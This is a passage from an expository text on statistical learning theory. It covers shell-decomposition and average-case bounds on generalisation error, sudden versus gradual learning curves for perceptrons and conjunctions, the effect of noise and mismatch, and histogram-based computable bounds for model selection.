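In other problems, the error of a random survivor and the error of the worst survivor can drop at different loads. In the three-peak class again, with N = 1,000 and α = 1.1, the shell at 0.40 has about 3 × 10¹⁶ survivors on average, and the shell at 0.05 has about 8 × 10¹⁸. A random survivor is then very likely to have an error of 0.05, but a learner that favors hypotheses in the other shell could still end up at 0.40. The error of a random survivor drops at α = 1.09, where the two shells are equally numerous, and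 the error of the worst survivor drops at 1.17.

In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire find three kinds of pessimism in VC theory: its bounds allow for the worst surviving hypothesis, the worst target and the worst distribution of inputs. Practitioners often complained that these bounds required far too many examples. The shell method deals with a particular target and input distribution, but it still allows for the worst surviving hypothesis.

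In 1991, Haussler and colleagues, including Opper and Schapire, analyzed the average hypothesis consistent with the examples instead of the worst one. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves* assumes that the target is drawn at random from a known prior distribution over the class, and compares the learner's error with the information that the next label provides.

Suppose that on the next input, hypotheses with 90% of the remaining prior probability predict 1, and the others predict 0. The target belongs to the larger group with probability 90%. A majority vote of the survivors is therefore wrong 10% of the time. A random survivor is wrong when it and the target belong to different groups, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. On average, the label provides 0.47 bits of information. Similar calculations for every possible split lead to the general result

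majority-vote error ≤ random-survivor error ≤ ½ × (expected information in bits).

The random survivor's error is also at most twice that of the majority vote. Both errors have a lower limit too, because a learner that rarely errs can predict most labels, and a predictable label provides little information. If the next label provides 0.2 bits of information on average, both errors are between about 3% and 10%.

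The information from successive labels adds up, so these bounds also limit the total number of mistakes. If the target is one of 2^N equally likely hypotheses, all the labels together can provide at most N bits. A learner that picks a new random survivor after every example therefore makes at most N/2 mistakes on average, however long training lasts. Haussler and colleagues also proved that with independent random inputs, each label provides no more information on average than the one before it. The mth label therefore provides at most N/m bits on average, and the learner mislabels that example with probability at most N/(2m).

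For the binary perceptron this gives a bound of 1/(2α), or 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.35 at α = 1.448. The bound decreases smoothly and does not show the jump, because it uses only the total number of hypotheses. The same approach works for infinite classes, where the total information is at most the logarithm of the number of ways the class can label the m inputs, and the VC dimension limits that number. VC theory therefore follows from the average-case theory under the least favourable prior and inputs.

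### Sudden or slow, depending on the target

The entropy curve of the binary perceptron is the same for every target, because every weight vector has the same number of neighbours at each distance. Haussler and colleagues found that for a class of simple logical rules, the curve depends on the target.

Each input consists of N random bits. A conjunction outputs 1 if all the bits in a chosen subset are 1, for example if bits 2 and 5 are both 1. There are 2^N such rules, including one with an empty subset, which always outputs 1. The class also includes a rule that always outputs 0.

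Suppose first that the target always outputs 1. A conjunction of i bits agrees with it on a fraction 2⁻ⁱ of the inputs, so its error is 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, and it survives m examples with probability 2⁻ⁱᵐ. There are at most Nⁱ such conjunctions, which gives an average of at most

(N/2ᵐ)ⁱ

survivors. The number N/2ᵐ is the same for every shell. All shells therefore empty together, when m passes log₂N. With t(N) = log₂N as the unit, the entropy bound is −ln(1 − ε) and the energy is α times the same function. For α below 1, entropy is greater than energy at every positive error. For α above 1, it is smaller at every positive error. The bound therefore jumps from one to zero at α = 1.

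On such a small scale, the N shells are too many to satisfy the condition in Theorem 4. But the average number of wrong conjunctions adds up to exactly (1 + 2⁻ᵐ)^N − 1, which goes to zero above α = 1.

Haussler and colleagues also worked out the true behaviour. Every training example has the label 1, so it eliminates any conjunction that includes a bit whose value is 0 in that example. Each example removes about half of the remaining bits. With 1,024 bits, an average of 32 remain after five examples. The conjunction of all 32 still fits the data, but its error is almost one. After ten examples an average of one bit remains, and after 15 there is a 97% chance that none do, which leaves only the target. So the jump is real in this case, not just a feature of the bound. A conjunction chosen at random from those that still fit makes almost the same jump, since its average error with 32 bits left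 is above 99.9%.

Now suppose the target always outputs 0. A conjunction of i bits is wrong on a fraction 2⁻ⁱ of the inputs, so longer conjunctions are both more numerous and closer to the target. The entropy bound is −ln ε, which crosses the energy curve at an error of 0.50 for α = 1, 0.38 for α = 2, 0.16 for α = 10 and 0.033 for α = 100. For large α, the error at the crossing falls roughly as (ln α)/α, without a jump.

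Counting the hypotheses at each error level shows why progress is slow. With 1,024 bits, the average number of surviving one-bit conjunctions, which have error 1/2, falls to one after 10 examples. This takes 46 examples for two-bit conjunctions, which have error 1/4, and 142 for three-bit conjunctions, which have error 1/8. Each halving of the error therefore takes several times as many examples as the one before.

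### Comparison with VC theory

VC and cardinality bounds both fall roughly as N/m for these classes. To guarantee that the teacher is the only hypothesis consistent with the examples, the bound must be below the smallest nonzero error. In the binary perceptron this error is about 0.64/√N, so the required number of examples grows as N^(3/2), whereas the shell method requires a number proportional to N. With 10,000 weights, the cardinality bound requires about 1.1 million examples and the shell method about 14,480. The cardinality bound allows for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ perceptrons at the smallest nonzero error, although only 10,000 perceptrons have that error.

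The difference between the two bounds is even larger for conjunctions when the target always outputs 1. The smallest nonzero error is then 1/2, so the cardinality bound requires a number of examples proportional to N, while the shell sum requires a number that grows as log₂N. With 1,024 bits and a required certainty of 99%, the cardinality bound needs more than 1,000 examples and the shell sum needs 17.

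The improvement requires knowing the entropy curve, which depends on the distribution of inputs and often on the target. In the conjunction problem, a learner would already have to know the target to tell whether 17 examples are enough. Haussler and colleagues therefore describe their theory as a way to understand learning curves and warn that applying it to real problems may be difficult. The restriction to finite classes is also serious, because the union bound diverges when there are infinitely many hypotheses.

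Other theorists fixed the class as well as the distribution while the number of examples grew. Schuurmans, in *Characterizing Rational Versus Exponential Learning Curves*, showed that the exponential tail of finite classes has no counterpart for continuous ones, where no learner can beat a rate of the 1/m type for every target and distribution. Bousquet and colleagues later classified the best achievable curves for realisable rules. According to Viering and Loog's summary, these curves can be exponential, follow a power law or converge arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Moran (2026) extend the classification to problems where no hypothesis is perfect and find four possible rates.

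These rates describe only the end of the learning curve. Theorem 4 describes the earlier part, where sudden drops occur, because the class grows with the number of examples.

### Whether a jump in the bound is a jump in the error

Haussler and colleagues warn that an upper bound, such as theirs for the binary perceptron, can jump even if the true error declines smoothly below it. They note that their bound still proves that any learner that fits the examples has zero error beyond 1.448 examples per weight, and that it has nearly the same shape as the curves from simulations and replica calculations.

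They also proved a lower bound, Theorem 5, to show that jumps of this kind can occur. For almost any entropy curve, they constructed a class in which the worst survivor's error closely follows the bound. The curve has to be continuous, start at zero, return to zero at ε = 1/2, and stay below one bit per unit of N.

The construction uses parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in a chosen subset of the input are 1. The target always outputs 0. The shell at error ε is defined using a region that contains a fraction 2ε of all inputs. Every hypothesis in the shell outputs 0 outside this region and follows its own parity function inside it. Each parity function outputs 1 on half of the region, so each hypothesis has an error of exactly ε. The shell contains 2^(s(ε)N) hypotheses, with entropy now measured in bits.

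Only examples that fall in the region can eliminate any of these hypotheses. About 2εm examples fall there, and eliminating the whole shell takes about s(ε)N. With fewer, at least one hypothesis survives with a fixed positive probability. The largest error among the surviving hypotheses is then at least the value of ε at the rightmost crossing of s(ε) and 2αε.

In the same units, the energy curve in Theorem 4 is −α log₂(1 − ε). It equals 2αε at errors of 0 and 1/2, and in between the two differ by a factor of at most 1.39. Theorem 4 therefore guarantees that each shell in this construction is empty at a load at most 39% above the load at which it can first empty. The true worst error has jumps and shadowed peaks, as the bound does.

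Therefore, no method that uses only the entropy curve can do substantially better in general. Improving on 1.448 for the binary perceptron requires more information about the problem, such as the correlations between surviving hypotheses that the replica calculation takes into account.

Theorem 5 applies to specially constructed classes and to the worst survivor. Niles-Weed and Zadik (2021), in *It was "all" for "nothing"*, found a condition under which a jump in the bound implies a jump in the error of a random survivor. Their theorem covers a family of problems without label noise in which a learner must identify one of M equally likely candidates. If the labels are 0 and 1 with equal probability, each provides at most one bit, so identification takes at least log₂M examples. Suppose the average count, or any other argument, shows that with slightly more examples than this minimum, practically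 no wrong candidates survive except some that are almost identical to the target. Then slightly fewer examples than the minimum reveal almost nothing about the target.

The proof relies on the fact that a label provides at most one bit of information. To identify the target with the smallest possible number of labels, the learner has to gain almost a full bit from each one. If it already had useful knowledge of the target, it would predict some labels better than chance and gain less information from them. The learner therefore cannot have any useful knowledge of the target until almost the last example.

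One example is a sparse perceptron, in which k of the N weights have the same positive value and the rest are zero, with k much smaller than N. If M is the number of possible weight vectors, the minimum number of examples is log₂M, which is approximately k log₂(N/k) for large networks. With a million weights, 100 of them nonzero, log₂M is about 1,470. Well below this threshold, a random hypothesis that fits all the examples predicts hardly better than chance, and well above it the error is close to zero. Niles-Weed and Zadik proved that this abrupt change occurs for any k that grows more slowly than N. An earlier proof had required k to grow faster than N^(8/9).

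The condition does not hold for the binary perceptron, whose N weights are each +1 or −1. It has 2^N candidates, so the minimum is one example per weight. The average count rules out wrong candidates only above 1.448 examples per weight, and the true threshold, 1.245, is also above the minimum. The labels therefore provide less than one bit each on average, because the learner can predict some of them before the jump. Its error falls gradually from 0.5 as the first examples arrive, then drops suddenly at the threshold.

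## When no hypothesis is perfect: noise, mismatch and the loss of the sudden drop

The thresholds so far assume that some hypothesis makes no mistakes. In practice, labels contain errors, and the true rule rarely belongs to the learner's class. The best hypothesis then has a positive generalisation error, ε_min, and even it will make mistakes on a large enough training sample. The learner can only look for the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes. Haussler and colleagues extended their theory to such learners. Entropy and energy still compete, but the energy term changes, and the sudden drop often disappears.

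### Surviving by matching the best hypothesis

The version space now consists of the hypotheses with the fewest training mistakes. A hypothesis with error ε can belong to it only if it makes no more mistakes on the sample than the best hypothesis. The probability of this is no longer (1 − ε)^m, because a hypothesis that makes mistakes can still meet this condition if the best one makes at least as many.

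Examples that both hypotheses get right, or both get wrong, make no difference to the comparison. Let p₊ be the probability that only the worse hypothesis is wrong on an example, and p₋ the probability that only the best one is wrong. Then

p₊ − p₋ = ε − ε_min and p₊ + p₋ = v,

where v is the probability that the two hypotheses disagree.

Score each example +1 if only the worse hypothesis is wrong, −1 if only the best one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The worse hypothesis can survive only if its total score is zero or less. In that case exp(−λ × total) is at least 1 for any positive λ, so the probability of survival is at most the average of this exponential, which is

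(p₊ exp(−λ) + 1 − p₊ − p₋ + p₋ exp(λ))^m.

The best choice of λ has exp(−λ) = √(p₋/p₊), and it gives

Pr[survival] ≤ [1 − (√p₊ − √p₋)²]^m = [1 − v + √(v² − (ε − ε_min)²)]^m.

The energy function u(ε) is minus the logarithm of the bracket. If the best hypothesis is perfect, then p₋ = 0 and v = ε, so the bracket is 1 − ε as before.

The energy now depends on v as well as on ε. Suppose the best hypothesis has an error of 0.05 and a rival has an error of 0.10. If the rival is wrong on every input that the best one gets wrong, they disagree on 5% of inputs, and the best one is right on all of those. A single disagreement then eliminates the rival, and 90 examples reduce its chance of survival to 1%. If they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 15% of inputs, and the best hypothesis is wrong on a third of those. The bound on the rival's chance of survival then falls to 1% only after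 535 examples.

Mistakes that never coincide are the worst case, because v can never exceed ε + ε_min. Substituting this value gives an energy function that is valid for every problem:

u(ε) = −ln(1 − (√ε − √ε_min)²).

The rightmost crossing of s(ε) and αu(ε) bounds the error, just as it does for realisable rules.

### From 1/α to 1/√α

Even with a flat entropy curve, s(ε) = 1, the new energy changes the shape of the learning curve. Replacing u(ε) by the slightly smaller (√ε − √ε_min)² puts the crossing at √ε = √ε_min + 1/√α, so

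ε − ε_min = 1/α + 2√(ε_min/α).

The two terms are equal at α = 1/(4ε_min). For ε_min = 0.01, this is a load of 25.

| Load α | 1/α | 2√(ε_min/α) | Bound on ε − ε_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.163 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0073 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |

Early on, the error falls roughly as 1/α, as if a perfect hypothesis existed. Later it falls as 1/√α, so halving the remaining excess error takes four times as many examples. Haussler and colleagues note that Vapnik had already described this change of rate.

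It happens because the energy is approximately (ε − ε_min)²/(4ε_min) when ε is close to ε_min, so a hypothesis with half the excess error ε − ε_min has only a quarter of the energy. The learner compares the hypothesis's mistake count with that of the best hypothesis. Both counts fluctuate from sample to sample, so a small difference between them is reliable only in a large sample.

### A binary perceptron that cannot match its teacher

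To see how this affects a sudden drop, Haussler and colleagues returned to the binary perceptron. They set all the teacher's weights to +1 and required at least a certain fraction of the student's weights to be −1. This fraction determines ε_min. The entropy curve is the same as for the realisable perceptron, except that it is zero below ε_min, where there are no students. They combined this curve with the universal energy function.

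| ε_min | Wrong weights in the best student | Load at which the bound jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.448 |
| 0.005 | 0.006% | 2.063 |
| 0.01224 | 0.037% | 2.659 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | no jump |

At ε_min = 0.005 the bound still falls abruptly, from about 0.21 to about 0.012. The jump shrinks as ε_min increases and vanishes at ε_min = 0.01224. Above this value the bound decreases continuously, although it may still fall more steeply where the jump used to be.

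An ε_min of 0.01224 is a very small mismatch, corresponding to about four wrong weights in a perceptron with 10,000 weights. But the limit applies only to this bound, which assumes that the student and the best hypothesis never make the same mistake. Two perceptrons that share nearly all their weights make many of the same mistakes, so the true error could still jump at a larger mismatch.

### Noise in the inputs

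Haussler and colleagues used the actual disagreement in their other example. Here the student can have the same weights as the teacher, but the teacher labels inputs to which someone has added Gaussian noise. The student sees the inputs without the noise, so even a copy of the teacher sometimes gets the label wrong. If R is again the overlap between student and teacher, then

cos(πε) = R cos(πε_min) and v = arccos(R)/π.

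The bound still drops suddenly if ε_min is below 0.01969, but only to an error above ε_min. When ε_min = 0.01, the bound drops from about 0.20 to about 0.017 at a load of 2.118. The threshold of 0.01969 corresponds to noise whose standard deviation is about 6% of the inputs' standard deviation.

The jump no longer reaches the best possible error because noise makes nearly correct students harder to eliminate. With 10,000 weights, a student with one wrong weight disagrees with the teacher on about 64 of every 10,000 inputs. Without noise, the student would be wrong on all 64. With enough noise to make ε_min = 0.01, the label matches the teacher on about 41 of them and the student on about 23, so the wrong weight adds only 0.18 percentage points to the error instead of 0.64.

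When few weights are wrong, the excess error is now proportional to their number rather than to its square root. The entropy near ε_min therefore behaves like (ε − ε_min) ln[1/(ε − ε_min)], while the energy behaves like (ε − ε_min)^(3/2). Close enough to ε_min, the entropy is always larger, so some imperfect students remain at every load. Equating the two gives an excess error of order ((ln α)/α)².

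Sporre (1995), in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, studied an equivalent problem with the replica method. The teacher has more inputs than the student, and the inputs the student lacks act as Gaussian noise. At zero temperature Sporre allowed two different overlaps between replicas, as Krauth and Mézard had done for random labels. The calculation gives the same ((ln α)/α)² tail and a jump to an error above ε_min.

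The bound is less accurate about where the jump occurs. At ε_min ≈ 0.014, Sporre places it at 1.29 examples per weight, while the bound places it between 2.12 and 2.61. In the replica calculation, the jump disappears at ε_min ≈ 0.031, when the student is missing about 1% of the teacher's inputs. The bound correctly predicts that a little noise removes the jump, but underestimates how much is needed. In the high-temperature limit, the jump persists to an even higher ε_min of about 0.084.

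Sporre explains the disappearance of the sudden drop using two regions of weight space, one with poor generalisation and one with good. With little noise the regions are separate, and the student has to jump from one to the other. Noise enlarges both. Once the poor region is large enough to overlap the good one from the moment the good one appears, the two form a single region that moves gradually towards the teacher.

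Noise does not always have this effect. Haussler and colleagues also considered a learner that must recover a string of N bits from copies in which each bit is flipped independently with probability p. A majority vote on each bit gives the most likely string. For p = 0.1, a given vote after m copies is wrong with probability at most 0.6^m, so with 1,000 bits, 20 copies leave at most 0.04 wrong bits on average. The number of copies required grows as ln N, and on that scale the bound drops suddenly to zero. The noise only delays the drop, and the delay grows without limit as p approaches one half. Each bit has its own evidence, unlike the noisy perceptron's weights, so a larger N does not make a string with one wrong bit easier to confuse with the true string.

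### One exponent for the end of the curve

The late part of the curve depends only on how entropy and disagreement behave near the best hypothesis. Write Δ for the excess error, ε − ε_min. Haussler and colleagues use a slightly weaker but simpler energy function, Δ²/(2v). The crossing of entropy and energy is then at s = αΔ²/(2v), or

s·v/Δ² = α/2.

Suppose s·v is proportional to Δ^x for small Δ. The left-hand side is then proportional to Δ^(x−2), so the result depends on whether x is below or above 2.

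If x is less than 2, the left-hand side grows without limit as Δ goes to zero. However large α is, there is always a crossing close to Δ = 0, and it lies at

Δ ∝ α^(−1/(2−x)).

The error therefore follows a power law with exponent 1/(2 − x). The four combinations of a crude or exact entropy with a crude or exact energy for the noisy perceptron are all of this kind:

| Entropy near ε_min | Disagreement v near ε_min | x | Excess error | Size at α = 1,000, ignoring constants |
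|---|---|---|---|---|
| flat | constant | 0 | α^(−1/2) | 0.03 |
| flat | ∝ √Δ | 1/2 | α^(−2/3) | 0.01 |
| ∝ Δ ln(1/Δ) | constant | 1 | (ln α)/α | 0.007 |
| ∝ Δ ln(1/Δ) | ∝ √Δ | 3/2 | ((ln α)/α)² | 0.00005 |

The same perceptron has four valid bounds, and at this load the best is hundreds of times smaller than the worst. The logarithms come from the factor ln(1/Δ) in the entropy.

If x is greater than 2, the left-hand side goes to zero as Δ does, so its maximum is at some positive Δ. Once α/2 exceeds that maximum, the only crossing left is at Δ = 0, and the bound jumps to the best possible error. This assumes that the entropy is zero at ε_min, meaning that the number of hypotheses tied for best is not exponentially large. The noiseless binary perceptron has v = ε and an entropy of order ε² ln(1/ε), so x = 3 apart from the logarithm.

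At x = 2 the left-hand side approaches a constant. If it falls steadily from that constant as Δ increases, the bound declines continuously to zero at a finite load, in proportion to the distance from that load. With an extra factor of ln(1/Δ), the crossing condition instead makes ln(1/Δ) proportional to α, so the excess error decays exponentially and never reaches zero.

In later statistical theory, v plays a closely similar role. According to *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015), Tsybakov showed that a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes can improve faster than 1/√m if the labels are sufficiently clear near the boundary between the classes. Bartlett and Mendelson generalised this to what they called the Bernstein condition. For yes-or-no labels, it requires v to be at most a constant times Δ^b, for some b between 0 and 1. With a flat entropy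 curve, x equals b, so the exponent 1/(2 − x) rises from 1/2 to 1 as b goes from 0 to 1. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) derives the 1/m rate for b = 1 in a few lines, but notes that very rich classes generally cannot attain it. Using the exact entropy curve can raise the exponent above 1, because the curve accounts for how few hypotheses are nearly as good as the best.

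A blurred boundary gives the intermediate case, b = 1/2. Suppose the probability of a positive label rises smoothly through one half at the boundary. Moving the boundary a small distance changes the prediction on a proportional share of inputs, but the labels there are nearly coin flips, so the excess error grows only as the square of the distance. Kabashima and Shinomoto (1992), in *Learning Curves for Error Minimum and Maximum Likelihood Algorithms*, found the corresponding exponent of 2/3 for learners that minimise training mistakes. If the learner instead fits the label probabilities by maximum likelihood, the excess error falls as 1/m when the true probabilities belong to the fitted family. Otherwise the boundary generally settles in a worse place, and more data does not correct it.

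### Amari's four types and the annealed approximation

Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, had proposed a shorter classification of how learning curves end:

| Machine and labels | Generalisation error after m examples |
|---|---|
| deterministic machine, no noise, a single correct setting | ∝ 1/m |
| deterministic machine, no noise, a positive volume of correct settings | ∝ 1/m² |
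| deterministic machine, noisy labels | ∝ 1/√m |
| stochastic machine, noisy labels | constant + a term ∝ 1/m |

The 1/m² follows from the formula for exhaustive learning. When errors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean error was 1/(m + 2). If half of the settings are perfect and the errors of the other half are spread evenly, the mean error is 1/(m + 2)². This is because the perfect settings always remain, while the number of imperfect survivors and their typical error each fall as 1/m.

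These types include no jumps, no exponent of 2/3 and no exponential decay. They describe machines with adjustable parameters as the number of examples grows, and they rest on the annealed approximation, which is reasonable for the noiseless types but doubtful for the noisy ones. Seung and colleagues reported in 1991 that the approximation generally breaks down for unrealisable rules, and in 1992 they found that the high-temperature theory also fails in general to give the right shape of curve.

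Rare training sets again cause the failure, but the effect is more extreme. If the best hypothesis has an error of 0.1, it typically makes ten mistakes on a sample of 100 examples, so at β = 5 its weight in the Gibbs ensemble is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². Its average weight over all samples is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger by a factor of 10¹⁷. More than 90% of this average comes from the one sample in 38,000 on which the hypothesis makes no mistakes. A perfect hypothesis has a weight of 1 on every sample, so its average is not distorted in this way.

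Meir and Merhav (1995), in *On the Stochastic Complexity of Learning Realizable and Unrealizable Rules*, made the comparison exact for classes with a finite VC dimension. As m grows, the average of −(ln Z)/m approaches βε_min, whereas the annealed approximation gives −ln[1 − ε_min(1 − exp(−β))]. In the example, these values are 0.50 and 0.105. At any positive β, they agree only if ε_min is zero. The high-temperature formula gives the correct limit at every temperature, but only if the class does not grow with the sample.

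Haussler and colleagues' bounds avoid the problem by comparing each hypothesis with the best one on the same sample. An unusually easy sample reduces the number of mistakes both hypotheses make.

### Temperature and spin-glass phases

Seung and colleagues found that for unrealisable rules, the generalisation error does not necessarily increase with temperature, although one would expect tolerating training mistakes only to do harm when a perfect hypothesis is available. For example, suppose that on a sample of 100 noisy examples, one hypothesis with a generalisation error of 0.3 makes eight mistakes by luck, 1,000 hypotheses with an error of 0.1 make nine, and a billion with an error of 0.5 make 50. At T = 0 the learner picks the lucky one, with an error of 0.3. At T = 1 the 1,000 good ones have more than 99% of the weight, and the mean error is 0.1. At T = 5 the billion useless ones dominate,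 and the error is close to 0.5. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) had already examined how thermal noise can improve the generalisation of a perceptron trained on noisy examples.

Seung and colleagues also found that unrealisable rules can have genuine spin-glass phases. In the noiseless binary perceptron, the spin-glass state that coexists with perfect generalisation is only metastable, but for an unrealisable rule such a state can dominate the ensemble. This slows training and complicates the theory, since a single overlap no longer describes the typical pair of students.

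### Covering an infinite class with finite ones

The sum over shells diverges for continuous weights, so Haussler and colleagues proposed replacing the infinite class with a finite selection and treating the result as an unrealisable problem.

The selection is a γ-cover, a finite set of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the full class disagrees with some member of the set on at most a fraction γ of inputs. One can build it greedily by repeatedly adding a hypothesis that differs from all those already chosen on at least a fraction γ of inputs, until no such hypothesis remains. A class of VC dimension d has a cover of roughly (1/γ)^d hypotheses. The learner then picks the member of the cover that makes the fewest training mistakes. If the full class contains the target, the cover may still omit it, but the cover's best member has an error of at most γ.

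A finer cover contains a better hypothesis but also more bad ones, so the entropy curve rises while the energy curve shifts to the left. With 100 examples per unit of VC dimension, a flat entropy curve and the universal energy function, the bound on the error is about 0.22 for γ = 0.1, 0.099 for γ = 0.01, 0.087 for γ = 0.001 and 0.098 for γ = 0.0001. The bound is lowest near γ = 0.001.

Haussler and colleagues nevertheless called the restriction to finite classes the "most glaring weakness" of their theory. The covering bound applies to a learner that searches only the cover, not to an ordinary one that searches the full class. To choose γ, the learner that searches the cover would need the entropy curve for every cover, and these curves usually depend on the unknown target. They also knew of few natural infinite classes whose learning curves were not power laws, so they had little to test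 a more refined theory against. They were still trying to apply the VC dimension and related measures to each error shell separately, and no approach was yet clearly the best.

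## From 2000: counting hypotheses by their training error

The bounds of Haussler and colleagues require an entropy curve that the learner cannot know. But if the class is small enough, a learner can test every hypothesis on the training sample and count how many make no mistakes, one mistake, two mistakes and so on. Around 2000, researchers began to use this histogram of training errors in place of the unknown entropy curve. The histogram differs from the curve because, by chance, some hypotheses make fewer mistakes on the sample than their true error rates predict, and others make more.

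### A bound that a learner can compute

Langford and McAllester (2004), in *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, proved that the distortion is small enough for the histogram to give a valid bound. Their energy term also covers hypotheses that make training mistakes. If a hypothesis has generalisation error q, the probability that its training error on m examples is ê or lower is at most exp[−mD(ê‖q)], where

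D(ê‖q) = ê ln(ê/q) + (1 − ê) ln[(1 − ê)/(1 − q)].

For ê = 0 this is −ln(1 − q), the energy term for realisable rules. The same gap between q and ê is more likely when ê is above zero. On 100 examples, a hypothesis with an error of 0.1 makes no mistakes with probability at most 0.00003, while one with an error of 0.2 makes ten or fewer with probability at most 0.03.

Let n(q) be the number of hypotheses whose training error lies within a distance w of q, where

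w = 1/m + √[ln(16m²/δ)/(2m − 1)].

The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in a finite class has a generalisation error no greater than the largest q that satisfies

D(ê‖q) ≤ [ln(2n(q)) + ln(4m/δ)]/m.

If n(q) is zero, the first logarithm is taken to be zero. (Strictly, one rounds q up to a multiple of 1/m before counting.) The left-hand side is the energy per example and ln(2n(q)) is an estimate of the entropy, so the bound is again the rightmost place where entropy can match energy. The term ln(4m/δ) is the allowance needed to be right with probability 1 − δ at all m error levels at once.

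The proof has two steps. The first is the shell argument of 1996, with exp[−mD(ê‖q)] in place of (1 − q)^m.

The second step shows that 2n(q) is at least the number of hypotheses in the shell at q. Few hypotheses have a training error far from their true error. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, w is 0.10, and the probability that a given hypothesis has a gap this large between the two is below 10⁻⁸. The expected fraction of a shell with such a gap is therefore also below 10⁻⁸, whether or not its hypotheses fail on the same examples. By Markov's inequality, the probability that more than half of the shell has such a gap is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. At least half of the shell therefore almost certainly appears in the histogram within w of q, which explains the factor of 2.

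### Where the histogram helps and where it does not

Langford and McAllester motivate the bound with a class in which one hypothesis has zero training error and all the others have a training error of 1/2. Suppose the class has 2³⁰⁰ hypotheses, with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 as before. The cardinality bound allows for all 2³⁰⁰ having a small generalisation error, and guarantees only that the best one's error is below 0.19.

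In the histogram, the shells between 0.1 and 0.4 are empty. There are many hypotheses near 0.5, but even at q = 0.4 the energy is 0.51 per example, while the right-hand side of the condition is only 0.22, so their error is too high for any of them to plausibly fit the training data perfectly. That leaves only the successful hypothesis to count, and the bound falls to 0.012, nearly all of which comes from the confidence term.

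For a case with no gain, suppose that all 2³⁰⁰ hypotheses label examples at random, independently of one another. Each has a generalisation error of 0.5, but with so many hypotheses, the one with the fewest mistakes on 1,000 training examples makes only about 190. A learner that minimises training mistakes will choose it.

| Histogram of training errors | Lowest training error | Cardinality bound | Histogram bound |
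|---|---|---|---|
| one hypothesis at 0, the rest at 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.012 |
| spread around 0.5 by chance | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Both bounds in the second row are correct, since the chosen hypothesis is no better than a coin toss. The histogram bound is slightly worse because its confidence term is larger. It also gains little when the sample is small, because the window is then too wide to separate good hypotheses from bad ones. At δ = 0.05, w is 0.39 for 50 examples and 0.035 for 10,000.

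The random guessers also show how chance distorts the histogram. About 10⁵³ of them make exactly 300 mistakes, although none has a generalisation error of 0.3. Langford and McAllester describe the histogram as a "smeared out" version of the true counts. If s(q) is now the true entropy per example, and hypotheses err independently, the entropy that one observes at training error p is the maximum over q of

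s(q) − D(p‖q).

The maximum is often at a q higher than p, because so many more hypotheses have generalisation error q that those reaching training error p by chance outnumber the hypotheses whose generalisation error is p. If the class grows with the sample, this smearing of hypotheses across training errors persists however many examples there are. Langford and McAllester only outlined a proof of the formula.

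They did prove that the smearing is the only loss in the limit. For any entropy curve, they constructed a class of independently erring hypotheses for which the bound based on the true counts is exact. No other bound that uses only those counts and the training error can do better on all such classes.

The computable bound can jump, just as the 1996 bound does. In the first example, it stays at 0.012 as the class grows to 2⁷¹⁹ hypotheses, then jumps to 0.40 at 2⁷²⁰, because there are now enough hypotheses with error near 0.5 that one of them could fit the training set perfectly by chance. Demanding more confidence has the same effect as enlarging the class, so near a jump, a slightly smaller δ can change the guarantee from excellent to nearly useless.

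The theorem applies only to finite classes, a restriction that Haussler and colleagues had regretted. Langford and McAllester point out that a computer stores each real-valued parameter in a limited number of bits, so every class it can represent is finite. With 1,000 examples and a class that has ten parameters and a VC dimension of 10, the VC bound they use limits the true error of a hypothesis without training mistakes to 0.24 at 90% confidence. The cardinality bound gives 0.20 with 32 bits per parameter and 0.06 with 8 bits, provided that some hypothesis still fits all the examples after rounding to 8 bits.

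### Predicting the error from the same counts

An error bound allows for unlucky training samples, so it usually lies above the error that a learner actually reaches. In *Expected Error Analysis for Model Selection*, Scheffer and Joachims (1999) tried to predict the error itself for a learner that picks at random among the hypotheses with the fewest training mistakes. Scheffer (1999) gives the full derivation in *Error Estimation and Model Selection*.

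A hypothesis with generalisation error ε makes k mistakes on m examples with the binomial probability B(k; m, ε). It is among the best if every other hypothesis makes at least k. If mistakes are independent across hypotheses, the probability of being among the best is

W(ε) = Σₖ B(k; m, ε) × Πₕ Pr[h makes at least k mistakes],

where the product runs over all the other hypotheses h. If there are Q(ε) hypotheses with error ε, the predicted error of the learner is

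Σ ε Q(ε) W(ε) / Σ Q(ε) W(ε).

Scheffer also analyzed a class that grows while the share of hypotheses at each error stays fixed. Some hypotheses then fit every example, W(ε) becomes proportional to (1 − ε)^m, and the prediction reduces to the exhaustive-learning formula of Schwartz and colleagues. A larger class therefore raises the error if the additional hypotheses lower the share of very good ones, but not merely because it is larger.

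For example, if a Boolean target depends on three inputs, one in 256 functions of those inputs matches it exactly. If the learner also considers three irrelevant inputs, the share drops to one in 2⁶⁴, and most functions have errors close to 50%. After 50 random examples, a random function that fits them has an average error of 0.06% in the first case and 23% in the second. Scheffer compared predictions of this kind with simulations over 200 random targets, and the predicted and simulated curves nearly coincided.

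These predictions used the exact counts. In practice the counts are unknown, so Scheffer replaced them with the histogram of training errors, a step that Langford and McAllester's theorem later helped to justify. The histogram was used for model selection, here choosing how many inputs a decision tree may use. The standard method, ten-fold cross-validation, trains on nine tenths of the sample and tests on the rest, ten times for each candidate class. The histogram method requires no training until it has chosen a class. The table gives the average error of each method's final hypothesis.

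| Examples | Histogram of the whole class | Histogram from 1,000 random hypotheses | Ten-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
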